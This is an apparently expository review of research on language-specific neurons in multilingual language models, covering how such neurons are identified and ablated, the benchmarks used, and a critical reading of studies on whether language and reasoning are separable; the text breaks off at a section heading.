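# Whether Removing Language Neurons Spares Reasoning, Factual Recall and Task Ability

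## What language neurons are and how their removal is tested

A multilingual language model is one neural network that reads and writes text in many languages. Nobody assigns parts of the network to particular languages in advance, and training on mixed text shapes all of it at once. Researchers have nonetheless found "language neurons", which are single numerical units in the network that respond far more to one language, or a few related ones, than to the rest. When a researcher silences the French neurons while the model runs, its French gets worse, often badly. Researchers disagree about whether those neurons also contribute to other abilities, such as doing arithmetic, recalling the capital of Peru and answering exam questions.

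Nearly all the experiments use open models of roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, because silencing a neuron requires access to the network's internals.

### What counts as a neuron

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, typically 32 in a 7-billion-parameter model. In each layer, attention lets each token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and then the feed-forward block (also called the FFN or MLP) works on each vector separately. Both components add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

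In its simplest form the feed-forward block computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \text{act}(xW_1)\,W_2$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector of $d$ numbers, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, and act is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The middle step, $\text{act}(xW_1)$, yields a longer list, of $4d$ numbers in the classic design. Each number in that list is a neuron in the commonest sense of the word. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, write the same computation in a way that makes a neuron's job easier to picture:

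$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the neuron's value for the current token and $v_i$ is a fixed vector, row $i$ of $W_2$. The neuron adds $\alpha_i v_i$ to the residual stream, so it adds nothing when $\alpha_i$ is zero.

Newer models, including Llama and Mistral, use a gated version in which the block multiplies the vector by two matrices, applies an activation function to the first result, and multiplies the two results element by element: $\text{act}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \otimes xW_{\text{up}}$. A "neuron" can then mean either the gate value, $\text{act}(xW_{\text{gate}})$, or the full product. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) use the gate value in *Language-Specific Neurons*. Tezuka and Inoue use the product, as do Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, who measure the input to the block's last matrix. The choice can affect which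 neurons are picked, since the second factor can flip a number's sign or shrink it to almost nothing. It makes no difference when switching a neuron off, because a zero gate value makes the product zero.

In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a neuron most broadly, as any single row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) also counts columns, but only in the feed-forward block. Percentages from different papers therefore can't be compared directly. Tang and colleagues silence 1% of a model's neurons, or about 23,000 of the 2.29 million in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues silence around 0.13%, but they count neurons differently and count some units twice, since zeroing column $k$ of the up matrix and zeroing row $k$ of the matrix after it silence the same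 unit.

A few studies ablate something other than neurons. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes zeroing individual weights that proved important for one language during fine-tuning. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) remove a language subspace, meaning the directions in the model's internal state along which the averages for different languages differ. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "language neurons" in a different sense, for the units behind general linguistic skill, such as getting the syntax right, rather than units specific to a language such as French or Chinese.

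### How researchers pick the neurons

The standard reference point is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, from Tang and colleagues. It rests on counting. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through a model and recorded, for every neuron, the share of tokens on which its activation rose above zero. Call that share $p_k$ for language $k$. They then divided the shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and took the entropy:

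$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

Entropy is low when one language has nearly all of the total and highest when the languages share it evenly. Take a neuron that is active on 80% of tokens in Spanish text, 10% in Chinese and 10% in Vietnamese. The shares already add up to 1, so its LAPE is

$$-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64$$

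in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A neuron equally active in all three languages would score $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Tang and colleagues keep the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores.

Dividing by the sum removes information about how often a neuron fires. Activation probabilities of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01 also give 0.64, though that neuron hardly ever fires. Tang and colleagues therefore also require that a neuron's activation probability in at least one language exceed the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model, which was 0.515 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. This requirement would exclude the rarely firing neuron but keep the Spanish one.

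*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the score also depends on which languages are compared. If we add Portuguese to the example and the neuron is also active on 80% of Portuguese tokens, its LAPE rises to 1.04, although the neuron itself has not changed. LAPE also registers only whether an activation is above zero. The activation functions in these models can output negative values (SiLU, a common one, dips to about −0.28), and those values can carry information. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a neuron whose values are all positive but fall in separate ranges for different languages, so that its LAPE is the same as that of a neuron with no language preference.

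LAPE measures selectivity, or how unequally a neuron responds to different languages. Le and Li base their criticism of LAPE on the difference between selectivity and necessity, which is how far performance falls without the neuron.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues start from effect instead. Their method, Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection (PLND), takes a document $c$ and a neuron $N$ in layer $i$, and measures how far the layer's output moves when the neuron's weights go to zero:

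$$\text{Imp}(N \mid c) = \lVert T_i^{\setminus N}(h_i) - T_i(h_i) \rVert_2$$

Here $h_i$ is the layer's input, $T_i$ is the intact layer, and $T_i^{\setminus N}$ is the layer without the neuron. A neuron belongs to a language if its importance reaches a fixed threshold on every document in that language's sample. ("Parallel" refers to a shortcut that scores many neurons at once.) This comes closer than LAPE to testing whether a neuron is necessary, but only within its own layer, and a neuron can change that layer's output considerably without changing the final answer. The formula also doesn't compare languages, so a neuron that matters for every language counts as belonging to each of them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report that such neurons make up 0.02% of the total, and they reran their mathematics test without removing these neurons.

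### Switching neurons off

To ablate a neuron is to remove its contribution while the model runs, usually by setting its value to zero, as Tang and colleagues, Le and Li, and Armstrong and colleagues all do. Zero is convenient but somewhat arbitrary, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is not guaranteed to be a neutral value for a component. If a neuron's value is normally around 0.4, zero is unusual for it, and because every component reads from and writes to the same residual stream, the change can disrupt later components that were working properly. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason the field regards zeroing as the harsher choice. Some of the damage measured after zeroing may therefore come from the unusual value rather than from the loss of the neuron's contribution.

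The alternatives replace the neuron's value with another one. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average over a reference set of texts, resample ablation uses its value on a different input, and optimal ablation uses the constant that hurts the model's performance least. The reference set matters a great deal because, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the set and keep whatever is constant. If a neuron averages 2.0 on French text and 0.3 on everything else, fixing it at 2.0 removes the variation between French sentences but keeps the signal for French, while fixing it at 0.3 removes that signal too.

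The distribution-aware method replaces each neuron's value with its mean over the non-target languages. Mondal and colleagues instead use zero or the mean, 90th percentile or 10th percentile of the neuron's values on target-language text. They were trying to make the neurons more useful, so their "mean" runs don't usefully count as removals. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) also holds language neurons at fixed values, to change how often the model writes in a given language.

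Zeroing neurons does not always overstate the damage from removing them. Mondal and colleagues argue that zero may not really deactivate a neuron, because zeroing made the model worse at predicting text without, as they read their results, a matching fall in task scores. Another explanation is that zero does deactivate the neurons but the task does not need them. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that, in networks that classified small photographs, setting neurons to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean activation. It seems safest to treat every ablation result as specific to both the neurons removed and the value that replaced them.

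Damage alone proves little, because removing any 1% of a network might do some. Researchers therefore run a random control, ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons and comparing the results. Random removal sometimes has almost no effect. In a summarisation test by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, it left one model's average score at 26.7, against 26.6 before. But when Armstrong and colleagues silenced a random 2% of neurons in three models, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 37.3% to 29.3% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 40.7% to 34.0% in Mistral-7B, and rose from 30.7% to 36.0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They therefore report damage net of the random run, and attribute the rise to sampling variability. That is plausible, since the scores move in steps that suggest a sample of only about 150 problems, but it means a gap of a few points in either direction may be luck. *A Study of Crosslinguistic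 Influence in Language Models* (2026) makes an easy improvement by repeating the random draw with five different seeds.

Random control neurons can match language neurons in number but still differ in layer and activity. LAPE neurons are concentrated in the first and last layers, while a random draw from the whole network lands mostly in the middle. Tezuka and Inoue draw their controls from the same layers as the neurons under test. LAPE's second condition also ensures that every chosen neuron is unusually active in at least one language. A random neuron is typically less active, so removing it disturbs the model less. A control matched only on number therefore probably has too small an effect, which makes language neurons look more distinctive than they are.

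### The measures and their floors

Perplexity is the simplest measure of harm. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so higher is worse. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Several papers report the logarithm of perplexity instead, where a rise of 1 nat means perplexity has grown by a factor of 2.7. Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the model's free-form answers from 1 to 10, but they deliberately left out mathematics and coding questions, so the ratings barely measure reasoning.

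For task ability, researchers lean on a handful of standard tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems in English and give a number | about 0% |
| MGSM | Solve 250 of the GSM8K problems in translation | about 0% |
| MMLU | Answer four-option exam questions across 57 subjects; translated versions exist | 25% |
| XNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 33% |
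| XQuAD | Find the answer to a question in a given paragraph | about 0% |
| X-CSQA | Answer five-option common-sense questions | 20% |

The right-hand column matters because guessing scores 25% on a four-option test, so a model that starts at 30% has only five points to lose. Le and Li's unmodified LLaMA-2 7B model was given three four-option tests, and scores 45.8% on MMLU, 34.7% on C-Eval (a Chinese exam) and 37.2% on the Vietnamese part of Belebele (a reading test). If that model lost its Chinese and fell back on guessing, its C-Eval score would fall by less than ten points. In the experiments of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, Mistral scores 14.1% on the Russian part of X-CSQA before any ablation, which is worse than guessing. Scores on tests with free answers can't fall below zero, and their other model, Vicuna, starts at only 10% on the Russian MGSM problems. XNLI leaves more room for a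 drop in the work of Mondal and colleagues, whose models start between 66.8% and 80.5%.

XQuAD scores depend on the scoring rule. Mondal and colleagues report both exact match and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the same Llama 3.1 answers in Vietnamese score 41 on exact match and 73.5 on F1. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues use X-CSQA as their test of knowledge, but its questions are about common sense, which is not quite the same as remembering a date or a capital city.

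Language fidelity is the share of answers that are in the language of the question. Zhao, Guo and colleagues measure it with GlotLID, a program that recognises more than 1,600 languages. In their tests, the unablated Qwen-3-8B in thinking mode got 84% of MGSM problems right but had a language fidelity of 27%, so a high MGSM score is weak evidence that a model can still write in the language of the problem.

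### What "spares ability" can mean

A report that a model can still do mathematics after its French neurons are silenced could mean that it still solves problems in French, in German or in English. Papers are not always clear about the language of the test.

Ability in the ablated language is the hardest to interpret. A model that can no longer understand a French question will get it wrong even if its arithmetic is intact, so a low score alone cannot distinguish lost reasoning from lost reading. Ability in other languages is a better test of whether the French neurons were doing general work, although related languages complicate it because they can share neurons. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese overlap. English needs separate treatment because it dominates the training data of many of these models, and some researchers hold that their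 middle layers work in something close to English whatever the question's language. If so, English scores can hold steady while scores in other languages fall. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues look for that pattern. They subtract the average change in the other languages from the change in English, and take a high value as a sign that the neurons are language-specific and matter for the task. Armstrong and colleagues silence Spanish or Chinese neurons and then run GSM8K in English, so their result only measures the effect on ability in English.

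A property is decodable if a simple classifier can read it off the model's internal state, and detachable if it can be removed with little effect on the model's other abilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that academic subjects were decodable but not detachable. Their classifier told four groups of subjects apart with over 85% accuracy, but none of the 939,008 neurons across three models had more than 60% of its activity on a single group, and silencing a group's top neurons hurt that group, on average, at most 2.4 times as much as the others. This finding does not extend to languages. When the comparison was between English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed the 60% mark, and silencing them hurt almost only the targeted category.

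In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) could identify a sentence's language from the internal state of Llama 3.2 1B at every layer, including middle layers that other researchers treat as language-neutral. They used the internal state as a whole and did not look for the neurons responsible, so their result does not show whether the language information could be removed while keeping the rest.

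## The view that language and reasoning are separate

A paper by Zhao, Guo and colleagues for the NeurIPS conference of December 2025 makes the strongest case for the view that language and reasoning are separate. To test whether ten models need their language information to solve problems, they weakened the signals that mark a text as Thai or French. The view only requires that scores hold steady, but average scores on mathematics, common-sense and exam questions went up slightly.

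### The analogy with the brain

The hypothesis comes from neuroscience. The human brain's language network is a set of regions that are active when people understand or produce sentences. Zhao, Guo and colleagues cite studies of deductive inference, algebra and mathematical knowledge in which this network stayed largely inactive while people reasoned. They also cite an argument that human language is a tool for communication more than for thought. If models are like brains in this respect, a reasoning skill that a model learned mostly from English text could work in every language it can read, as long as the language signals don't interfere.

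The analogy is loose because the brain studies compare reasoning with language in general, whereas Zhao, Guo and colleagues remove only what makes one language differ from another. They leave in place whatever French and Thai share, which presumably includes a lot of grammar and word meaning. A model could therefore pass their test and still do all its reasoning with general language mechanisms.

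The improvement also doesn't quite fit the analogy. If reasoning ran in a separate system, removing language signals should not affect it. A gain suggests that the signals were reaching the reasoning and disturbing it, and Zhao, Guo and colleagues at one point call their result evidence of entanglement. The experiment can therefore support, at most, the weaker claim that language and reasoning mix when the model runs normally but a researcher can separate them.

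### Finding the language subspace and removing it

The method starts with 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, which Google Translate had put into ten languages. Zhao, Guo and colleagues run the problems through a model and record, at every layer, the vector for the last token of each problem. They use the last token because attention lets it draw on everything before it. Then they average these vectors for each language $l$:

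$$m_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_l^i$$

The problems are the same in every language, so their mathematical content should largely cancel when we compare the averages for two languages, leaving the systematic differences between, for example, the French and Thai problems.

The averages become the columns of a matrix $M$, with one row for each of the $d$ numbers in the vector and one column for each of the $L$ languages. The next step splits this matrix into a shared part and a language-specific part:

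$$M \approx M_a \mathbf{1}^\top + M_s \Gamma^\top$$

$M_a$ is a single vector shared by all the languages. The $r$ columns of $M_s$ are the directions along which the languages differ, and $\Gamma$ gives how far each language lies along each direction. To find these directions, the algorithm subtracts the mean of all the languages from every column and applies singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds the perpendicular directions accounting for most of the remaining variation. A second pass adjusts $M_a$ until it is perpendicular to all the language directions, then recomputes those directions. Since $r$ must be smaller than the number of languages, the language subspace has at most about ten of the model's several thousand dimensions.

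To remove the language component from an internal state $h$, the method projects it out:

$$\hat{h} = h - \lambda\, M_s M_s^\top h$$

The paper writes the two factors in the opposite order, which doesn't fit the stated shape of $M_s$. The product $M_s^\top h$ measures how far the state lies along each language direction. Multiplying by $M_s$ turns those measurements back into a vector, and $\lambda$ sets how much of that vector to subtract. Suppose a state has a value of 3 along a language direction and 4 along some other direction. The 4 stays the same whatever $\lambda$ is. The 3 becomes 0 when $\lambda = 1$, 1.8 when $\lambda = 0.4$, and 4.2 when $\lambda = -0.4$, so a negative $\lambda$ amplifies the language signal.

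In the main experiments, Zhao, Guo and colleagues try values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.4 in the middle layers and from −0.4 to 0 in the higher ones, so they never use $\lambda = 1$. Each edited middle layer therefore keeps at least 60% of its language component, although edits in consecutive layers compound because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The negative values in the higher layers are meant to ensure that a Thai question still gets a Thai reply. They amplify whatever language signal is still present but don't restore what the middle layers lost.

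They also edit only the prompt tokens. Everything the model writes afterwards, including its working, passes through unedited layers, though it still attends to the edited prompt. Eight of the ten models write long chains of working before they answer, so most of their computation happened with the language signals in place. The experiment therefore seems to test less than the headline claim suggests.

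The experiment mostly tests whether a model still works when it has less information about the question's language, and only indirectly tests whether it can reason without any such information.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues checked in two ways that the subspace concerns language. They plotted the internal states of Qwen-2.5-7B before and after the projection, and the clusters for different languages were closer together afterward. They also measured language fidelity. As they removed more of the subspace, fidelity fell and the model answered more often in English.

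### The scores

The ten models range from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and most belong to or derive from Alibaba's Qwen family. They answered mathematics problems from MGSM in 11 languages, exam questions from M-MMLU (a machine translation of MMLU) in eight, and XWinograd questions in five. In XWinograd, the model picks which of two options fits a blank in a sentence, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives average scores across languages, in per cent, before and after ablation.

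| Model | MGSM accuracy | MGSM language fidelity | M-MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 56.4 → 58.5 | 90 → 91 | 52.6 → 56.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.8 → 70.8 | 80 → 84 | 61.3 → 63.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 68.1 → 69.7 | 28 → 28 | 58.1 → 61.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 79.6 → 80.0 | 27 → 27 | 71.2 → 71.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.2 → 85.4 | 27 → 27 | 73.9 → 76.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.1 → 58.5 | 91 → 92 | 41.6 → 45.5 |
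| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.7 → 48.2 | 84 → 84 | 48.5 → 52.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.2 → 67.2 | 94 → 95 | 68.1 → 71.1 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 69.6 → 71.2 | 56 → 56 | 69.9 → 73.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.3 → 84.6 | 56 → 60 | 76.3 → 79.1 |

Every average rises, by 0.5 to 3.5 points on MGSM and 0.5 to 4 points on M-MMLU. The largest single gain is on XWinograd, where Qwen-2.5-7B goes from 68.1% to 74.0%. The directions came from mathematics problems alone but also helped on common sense and exam knowledge, which counts in the method's favour.

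Zhao, Guo and colleagues stress the benefit for languages with little training data, citing Swahili scores that more than double in some cases. On MGSM, the only doubling is in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from 3.2% to 6.4%, or 8 more problems out of 250. Swahili scores fell in two of the ten models.

They also varied the strength of the ablation in three models. MGSM accuracy rose as they removed more of the language component and fell when they amplified it, most steeply in QwQ-32B.

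A slope like that is hard to explain by chance, and it is better evidence than the table because it doesn't depend on picking one good setting.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues report that QwQ-32B's accuracy in Thai rises by more than ten points as the ablation gets stronger, while language fidelity drops from 0.9 to below 0.4. The unmodified model already scores 89.2% in Thai, so they almost certainly measured the gain from a setting where language signals were amplified. Much of the gain may therefore show that amplifying language signals does harm, which could be true of amplifying almost anything. The accuracy and fidelity figures may also come from different interventions, since the researchers examined accuracy in the middle layers and fidelity in the higher ones.

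The choice of layer mattered more for fidelity than for accuracy. Ablation in the lower and middle layers generally raised MGSM scores and left fidelity stable. Ablation in the upper layers made models stop using the language of the question in their working and answers. Other research also suggests that later layers control the output language.

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) reports that a small set of dimensions, from the intermediate layers to the last, can be used to switch the output language while preserving the meaning. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) describes a similar method, which uses a projection to remove the language component during generation so that small models don't switch languages unintentionally. Both results fit the idea that a few directions encode much of the information about which language a model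 is using, though neither result concerns reasoning.

### How much of the gain is real

If a model gets 70% of the 250 MGSM problems right in one language, the standard error of that score is about 2.9 points, so a rise of one or two points in a single language is weak evidence of improvement. An average over 11 languages has a smaller standard error, but not as small as 2,750 independent problems would give, because the same 250 problems recur in every language.

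Zhao, Guo and colleagues report two sets of MGSM scores for the unmodified Qwen-2.5-3B, which give a rough measure of this noise. Japanese is 59.6% in the first set and 56.0% in the second, and the overall average is 56.4% in the first and 55.8% in the second. Russian differs far more, at 60.8% and 71.2%, but the lower figure is probably a misprint. The 11 scores in that set average 55.7%, not the stated 56.4%, and a Russian score of 68.4% would account for the difference. If so, Russian rose by about 5 points after ablation instead of 13, and the model's average gain is still about 2 points. The average also rose after ablation in the second set, from 55.8% to 59.0%.

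A more serious problem is how they chose $\lambda$. They ran a grid search "to find the best results", and the first version of the paper, from May 2025, doesn't describe a separate set of problems for choosing it. If they used the test problems, the reported scores are too high. The grid also includes $\lambda = 0$ for both groups of layers, which means no ablation, so the best setting could hardly score below the baseline. Ten gains out of ten are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem.

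Suppose the ablation did nothing, and chance moved each run's average by about 0.4 points, in line with the gap between the two baseline runs. The best of ten settings would then beat the baseline by about 0.6 points on average. That is enough to explain the gain for Qwen-3-4B and much of the gain for Qwen-2.5-7B, but far too little to explain the 3.5-point gain for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Myriad smaller choices, such as which layers count as the middle ones, could add to the bias.

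The same version of the paper contains no run with a control subspace, which would show whether weakening other directions helps just as much. A good control would use directions along which the states vary just as much for some other reason, such as the topic of the problem. Ten directions picked at random from several thousand would not be a fair control, because they hold almost none of a state's content and removing them would have almost no effect.

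The other two tests are smaller. M-MMLU scores vary in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per language. The French XWinograd scores are consistent with a set of 83 questions, so Qwen-2.5-7B's rise from 62.7% to 73.5% amounts to nine more correct answers.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues also compare ablation with further training on translated mathematics problems, using Qwen-2.5-3B. Ablation brought the MGSM average to 59.0%, close to the 60.3% from reinforcement learning and well above the 49.1% from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. The fine-tuning figure looks unreliable because all 11 of its language scores are multiples of ten. With 250 problems per language, scores would move in steps of 0.4 points, so the figure may come from only ten problems per language.

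The gains may still be real, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence that ablation does little harm. The view that language and reasoning are separate requires only that ablation does little harm. A grid search that includes zero would also hide harm, because the best setting could be no ablation at all. The strength curves would reveal such harm, but they show accuracy rising as the language component shrank.

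### Language-free or closer to English

Even if the gains are real, the ablation may help by making the internal states that reach the later layers for a Thai question more like those for an English one, and the model reasons best about English questions. In the plots of Qwen-2.5-7B's internal states, the projection moved the other languages towards English, while the English states barely changed. Even Chinese moved, although Qwen's training data contains a lot of it. On this explanation, the model would still be reasoning in a favoured language, so the gains wouldn't show that it can reason without one.

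*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to this reading. It found that reasoning models are less accurate when made to think in the user's language, and that they often revert to English otherwise. In Zhao, Guo and colleagues' experiments, the three Qwen-3 models had low language fidelity on MGSM even before any ablation, so they were probably already answering most questions in English.

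The table rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that ablation works by making models answer in English. Fidelity barely changed in most models and rose in a few, perhaps because the higher layers were amplified. Ablation could still shift models towards English internally, since the language of an answer doesn't show in what form the model worked it out.

Qwen-2.5-7B went from 73.0% to 78.0% on the English part of XWinograd and from 74.5% to 78.0% on the English part of M-MMLU. If the projection barely changes English states, gains this large are hard to explain by either less interference from language or a move towards English. Selecting the best setting would explain them, and so would a general benefit of the edit that has little to do with language.

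There is also evidence that English isn't always the best language to reason in.

*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, a paper on prompting in several languages, reports that non-English answers are often more accurate than English ones, and that models frequently do best when their language is unconstrained. It hypothesizes that the choice of language changes how a model reaches its answer. If that is right, reasoning is not fully independent of language, even if it survives the loss of part of the language signal.

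### Directions and neurons

The subspace may also contain more than language. Comparing averages over the same problems cancels their content, but not other differences between languages. Swahili problems are harder for these models to understand, and machine translation is probably worse for some languages than for others. If a model's internal state contains a signal that a question is confusing, that signal will be stronger in the Swahili average than in the English one, and the method will count it as part of the Swahili language. Removing it might well help. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warn more generally that intervening on a subspace can change a model's output in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally represent the feature there.

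For the question of language neurons, the most important limitation is that the method removes directions and not neurons. The vector $v_i$ that a neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's value, can point partly along a language direction and partly elsewhere:

$$v_i = M_s M_s^\top v_i + (I - M_s M_s^\top)\, v_i$$

The first term lies inside the language subspace and the second outside it. Suppose a French neuron's vector has a component of 0.8 along a language direction and 0.6 along a direction that later layers use for arithmetic. When the neuron's value is 2, it adds 1.6 along the language direction and 1.2 along the arithmetic direction. Setting the neuron to zero removes both contributions, while a full projection removes only the 1.6, so later layers can still use the 1.2 for arithmetic.

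Projection could also remove a language signal that LAPE misses. Hundreds of neurons with no strong language preference could each add a little to the same language direction, and LAPE would find none of them.

Language and reasoning could therefore occupy separate directions in a model's activations and still share neurons. In some experiments, silencing language neurons leaves mathematical ability mostly intact, which fits the view of Zhao, Guo and colleagues. But their projection method cannot show what those neurons contribute besides language.

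## The view that language neurons also do the work of the task

If language neurons also help with tasks, zeroing them should lower scores much more than zeroing random neurons does. Two papers from EMNLP 2025, a natural language processing conference held in November, report such results.

Tezuka and Inoue silenced 1,000 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, in each of three models. One model's score on an exam fell from over 20% to zero, while silencing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. In *Disentangling Language Understanding and Reasoning Structures in Cross-lingual Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) silenced the neurons for one language at a time, which usually impaired reasoning in that language more than in the others.

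### Transfer neurons

Tezuka and Inoue start from a common account of multilingual models, in which early layers encode the question, middle layers process it in a form that languages share, and late layers convert the answer back into the original language. They propose that particular neurons, which they call transfer neurons, move the internal state between languages and this shared form. Type-1 neurons move it from the region typical of one language, such as Japanese, into a shared region, and Type-2 neurons move it back. Tezuka and Inoue search for Type-1 neurons in layers 1 to 20 and Type-2 neurons in layers 21 to 32 of three 32-layer models (LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse 8B).

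To locate these regions, they average last-token vectors for each language at every layer, as Zhao, Guo and colleagues do, using 1,000 sentences per language. The Japanese average is the centroid of the Japanese region. For the shared region they average the English and Japanese vectors, $h_{\text{en},k}$ and $h_{\text{ja},k}$, for the same sentences, which puts the shared centroid halfway between the two languages:

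$$C_{\text{shared}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{h_{\text{en},k} + h_{\text{ja},k}}{2}$$

A neuron's score is the amount by which its own contribution, $\alpha_i v_i$, brings the state closer to the target centroid $C$:

$$\text{Score}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\cos(h_k + \alpha_{i,k} v_i,\, C) - \cos(h_k,\, C)\Big]$$

Here $h_k$ is the state just before the feed-forward block adds its output, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose the state is (3, 4) and the centroid points along (1, 0), so their similarity is 0.6. A neuron that adds (1, 0) changes the state to (4, 4) and raises the similarity to 0.71, so it scores 0.11 on that sentence. The target is the shared centroid for Type-1 neurons and the language's own centroid for Type-2 neurons. Tezuka and Inoue take the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons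 of each type.

A neuron can score well as a Type-1 neuron without having much to do with Japanese. English and Japanese vectors at the same layer probably have a lot in common, and any neuron that adds some of what they share brings the state closer to the shared centroid. The score doesn't measure whether the state also moves away from the Japanese centroid.

But the neurons do seem to matter for meaning. In the middle layers, an intact model's states for a sentence and its translation are more alike than its states for two unrelated sentences. Silencing the Type-1 neurons sharply reduced this difference, while silencing random neurons barely changed it.

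### What their loss does to test scores

Tezuka and Inoue used MKQA, a set of 10,000 short factual questions in 26 languages, and looked at questions where the intact model had an F1 score above 0.5. The intact LLaMA3-8B had an average F1 between 0.64 and 0.66 on these questions. Silencing Type-1 neurons lowered it by 0.49 in Italian, 0.41 in Dutch, 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean, while the random control lowered it by at most 0.04. Most losses were smaller in Mistral and Aya, but Italian still had the largest loss in both (0.21 in Mistral and 0.28 in Aya), and Korean lost more in Aya (0.11) than in LLaMA3-8B.

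They then ran MMLU-ProX, a harder, multilingual version of MMLU. Each question has up to ten options, so guessing gives an accuracy of roughly 10%. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Language | Intact | Random control | Type-1 neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | Japanese | 20.3 | 20.0 | 0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Korean | 21.2 | 21.0 | 0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | French | 27.1 | 27.3 | 0 |
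| Mistral-7B | Japanese | 17.5 | 17.1 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Korean | 15.9 | 16.1 | 4.5 |
| Mistral-7B | French | 24.6 | 24.6 | 14.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Japanese | 26.5 | 26.4 | 16.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Korean | 27.0 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | French | 32.1 | 31.9 | 23.7 |

The zeros are striking but probably the least informative result here. A model that had lost all its knowledge and reasoning could still guess, and would get about one question in ten right. A score of exactly zero on thousands of questions suggests that LLaMA3-8B had stopped giving answers that the scoring program could recognise. When Tezuka and Inoue asked the same damaged model for emails and stories, it wrote gibberish in every language, which fits this explanation. Its internal states had also changed greatly. At layer 20, the average state for Dutch text had a cosine similarity of −0.09 with the undamaged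 model's, compared with 0.95 in Aya.

Aya provides much better evidence. With its Type-1 neurons silenced, it still wrote mostly coherent text, as far as Tezuka and Inoue could judge from 50 texts per language, relying partly on machine translation for Dutch, Korean and Italian. Yet it lost between 8 and 10 points on MMLU-ProX. If guessing scores 10%, that is over half of its margin above guessing in Japanese and nearly two-fifths in French. Its score on the mathematics questions in Japanese fell from 31.0% to 16.5%.

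The random control shows that losing any 1,000 neurons from these layers would not cause the same damage. But the damage could still come from a few neurons in the top 1,000 that nearly all text depends on. A method that selects influential neurons is likely to include them, while a random draw of 1,000 from about 287,000 candidates in LLaMA3-8B will usually miss them. Scores on English questions would help test this explanation, but Tezuka and Inoue report none. If Type-1 neurons only move non-English questions towards English, silencing them should do little harm in English.

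The pattern across languages also doesn't fit their hypothesis very well. They find that Dutch and Italian states lie close to the English ones from the first layers, so these languages should need the least help moving into the shared region. But on MKQA, Dutch and Italian lost the most in all three models. The MMLU-ProX results fit better, since French lost the smallest share of its score in both Mistral and Aya.

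### How many of them are language neurons

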